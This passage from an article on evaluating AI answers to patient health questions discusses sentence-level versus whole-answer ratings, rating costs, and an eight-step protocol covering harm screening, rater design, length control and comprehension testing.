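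Rating single sentences instead of whole answers also changed how the physicians compared with the models. Physicians scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness on whole answers but 0.99 on single sentences, while GPT-4 scored 0.92 and 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked the physicians down for writing shorter answers. They didn't test this directly, and some raters may have treated an omission as an error.

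#### What the ratings cost

Three ratings for each of 300 answers make 900 ratings in total. At the average times, whole-answer ratings would take about 60 hours and cost $1,500, and six-sentence ratings would take 115 hours and cost $2,900. A hospital that paid its doctors $150 an hour would spend about $9,000 on the whole-answer ratings.

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating three sentences instead of six. Rating three takes about as long as rating the whole answer, and the scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from six. However, the three sentences were among the six, and that overlap would produce a correlation of about 0.7 even if the sentences' scores were unrelated. Sampling is also unsafe for finding harm. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random three will include it only 38% of the time.

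### A protocol in eight steps

#### 1. Sample real questions

The test questions should come from people who might use the system, with their spelling mistakes and missing details left in. Enough of them should call for action, since a question about the date of an awareness day can't test actionability. Emergencies are rare in ordinary samples but matter most, so the set should include extra ones.

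QUEST's 100 to 130 answers are a reasonable start for comparing average ratings, but too few to rule out rare harm. If none of 130 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 2.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 answers, none of them harmful.

#### 2. Fix the audience and the rules

Evaluators should write down who the answers are for, including the readers' language and reading ability, and whether those readers will know that an AI wrote the answers. They should also record the model's version, instructions and settings, as CHART advises. They should set the weights and minimums at this stage, with patients involved, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular system.

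#### 3. Screen for accuracy and harm

Before seeing any answers, clinicians should list the facts and warnings that each answer needs. They should then read every answer in full. A sample of the questions should also include a sentence expressing distress, a mistaken belief, or both, because the warmth experiments found errors that did not appear with the plain questions.

An evaluation should report the share of harmful answers before any other score. It should then compare two systems' other qualities only on questions that both answered safely. If each system were scored on all of its own safe answers, one that failed the hardest questions would be judged only on the easier ones.

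#### 4. Pick one instrument for each quality

Evaluators who use two instruments for the same quality can report whichever result looks better. One workable set of instruments follows, with the raters for each.

| Quality | Instrument | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Dale-Chall formula | A program |
| Usefulness | "How far does this help with your question?", with a written meaning for each score | Patients or caregivers |
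| Actionability | PEMAT's seven actionability items, with the score for each item published | Trained raters |
| Empathy | One question about how well the answer recognises the person's situation | Patients or caregivers |
| Uncertainty communication | Paired questions, with and without a key fact, and a list of the doubts each answer should express | Clinicians |
| Alignment with patient values | Paired conversations with patients who want opposite things | Clinicians who don't know which preference the patient stated |

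The clinicians in the last row should record what the system recommends, so that evaluators can check whether its advice changed with the preference. When a patient has left out an essential fact, asking for it should count as a clear next step, even though such a question earns no credit under PEMAT.

#### 5. Assign raters to what they can judge

Clinicians should judge drug interactions, and patients should judge whether a frightened person would feel understood. If the budget allows, different people should rate usefulness and empathy, so that a rater's opinion of one doesn't influence their score for the other (the halo effect). Raters shouldn't know which system wrote each answer, but only 29% of the studies in QUEST's review reported hiding this. Raters can still know that all the answers came from an AI, if users will know that too.

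#### 6. Measure agreement

Raters should practise on about ten answers, discuss their disagreements and clarify the definitions before starting on new answers. The results should include raw agreement and a chance-corrected statistic for each quality.

QUEST recommends retraining raters and repeating the process until they reach consensus, such as a kappa of at least 0.7. This makes sense for rating correctness but not empathy. Caregivers disagree about warmth because they want different things, and training them to agree would remove the information the evaluator needs. For patients' ratings, it is better to recruit more people and publish the spread of scores.

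#### 7. Control for length

An evaluation comparing two systems should report the average length of each system's answers and give the ratings with and without an adjustment for length. It also helps to have both systems answer some of the questions again within the same word limit. If one system's lead in usefulness disappears under the limit, it was probably ahead because it wrote more. Writing more may still be a real advantage, but only if people read the extra text.

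#### 8. Check a subset against comprehension and decisions

Evaluators choose perhaps ten questions where a misunderstanding could do harm. They randomly assign readers to X's answers or Y's, then ask what the answer means and what the readers would do next. This is the most expensive step. If 70% of X's readers and 60% of Y's would choose the right action, a study needs about 350 readers per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

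The evaluator can then use the results to adjust the weights for the next evaluation. Suppose X's readers find its answers much easier to read than Y's readers find Y's, but are no more likely to know when to stop taking ibuprofen and call a doctor. X's 25-point lead in readability should then count for less. If Y's readers more often notice that kidney disease changes the advice, the evaluator has evidence, not just intuition, for giving uncertainty communication more weight.
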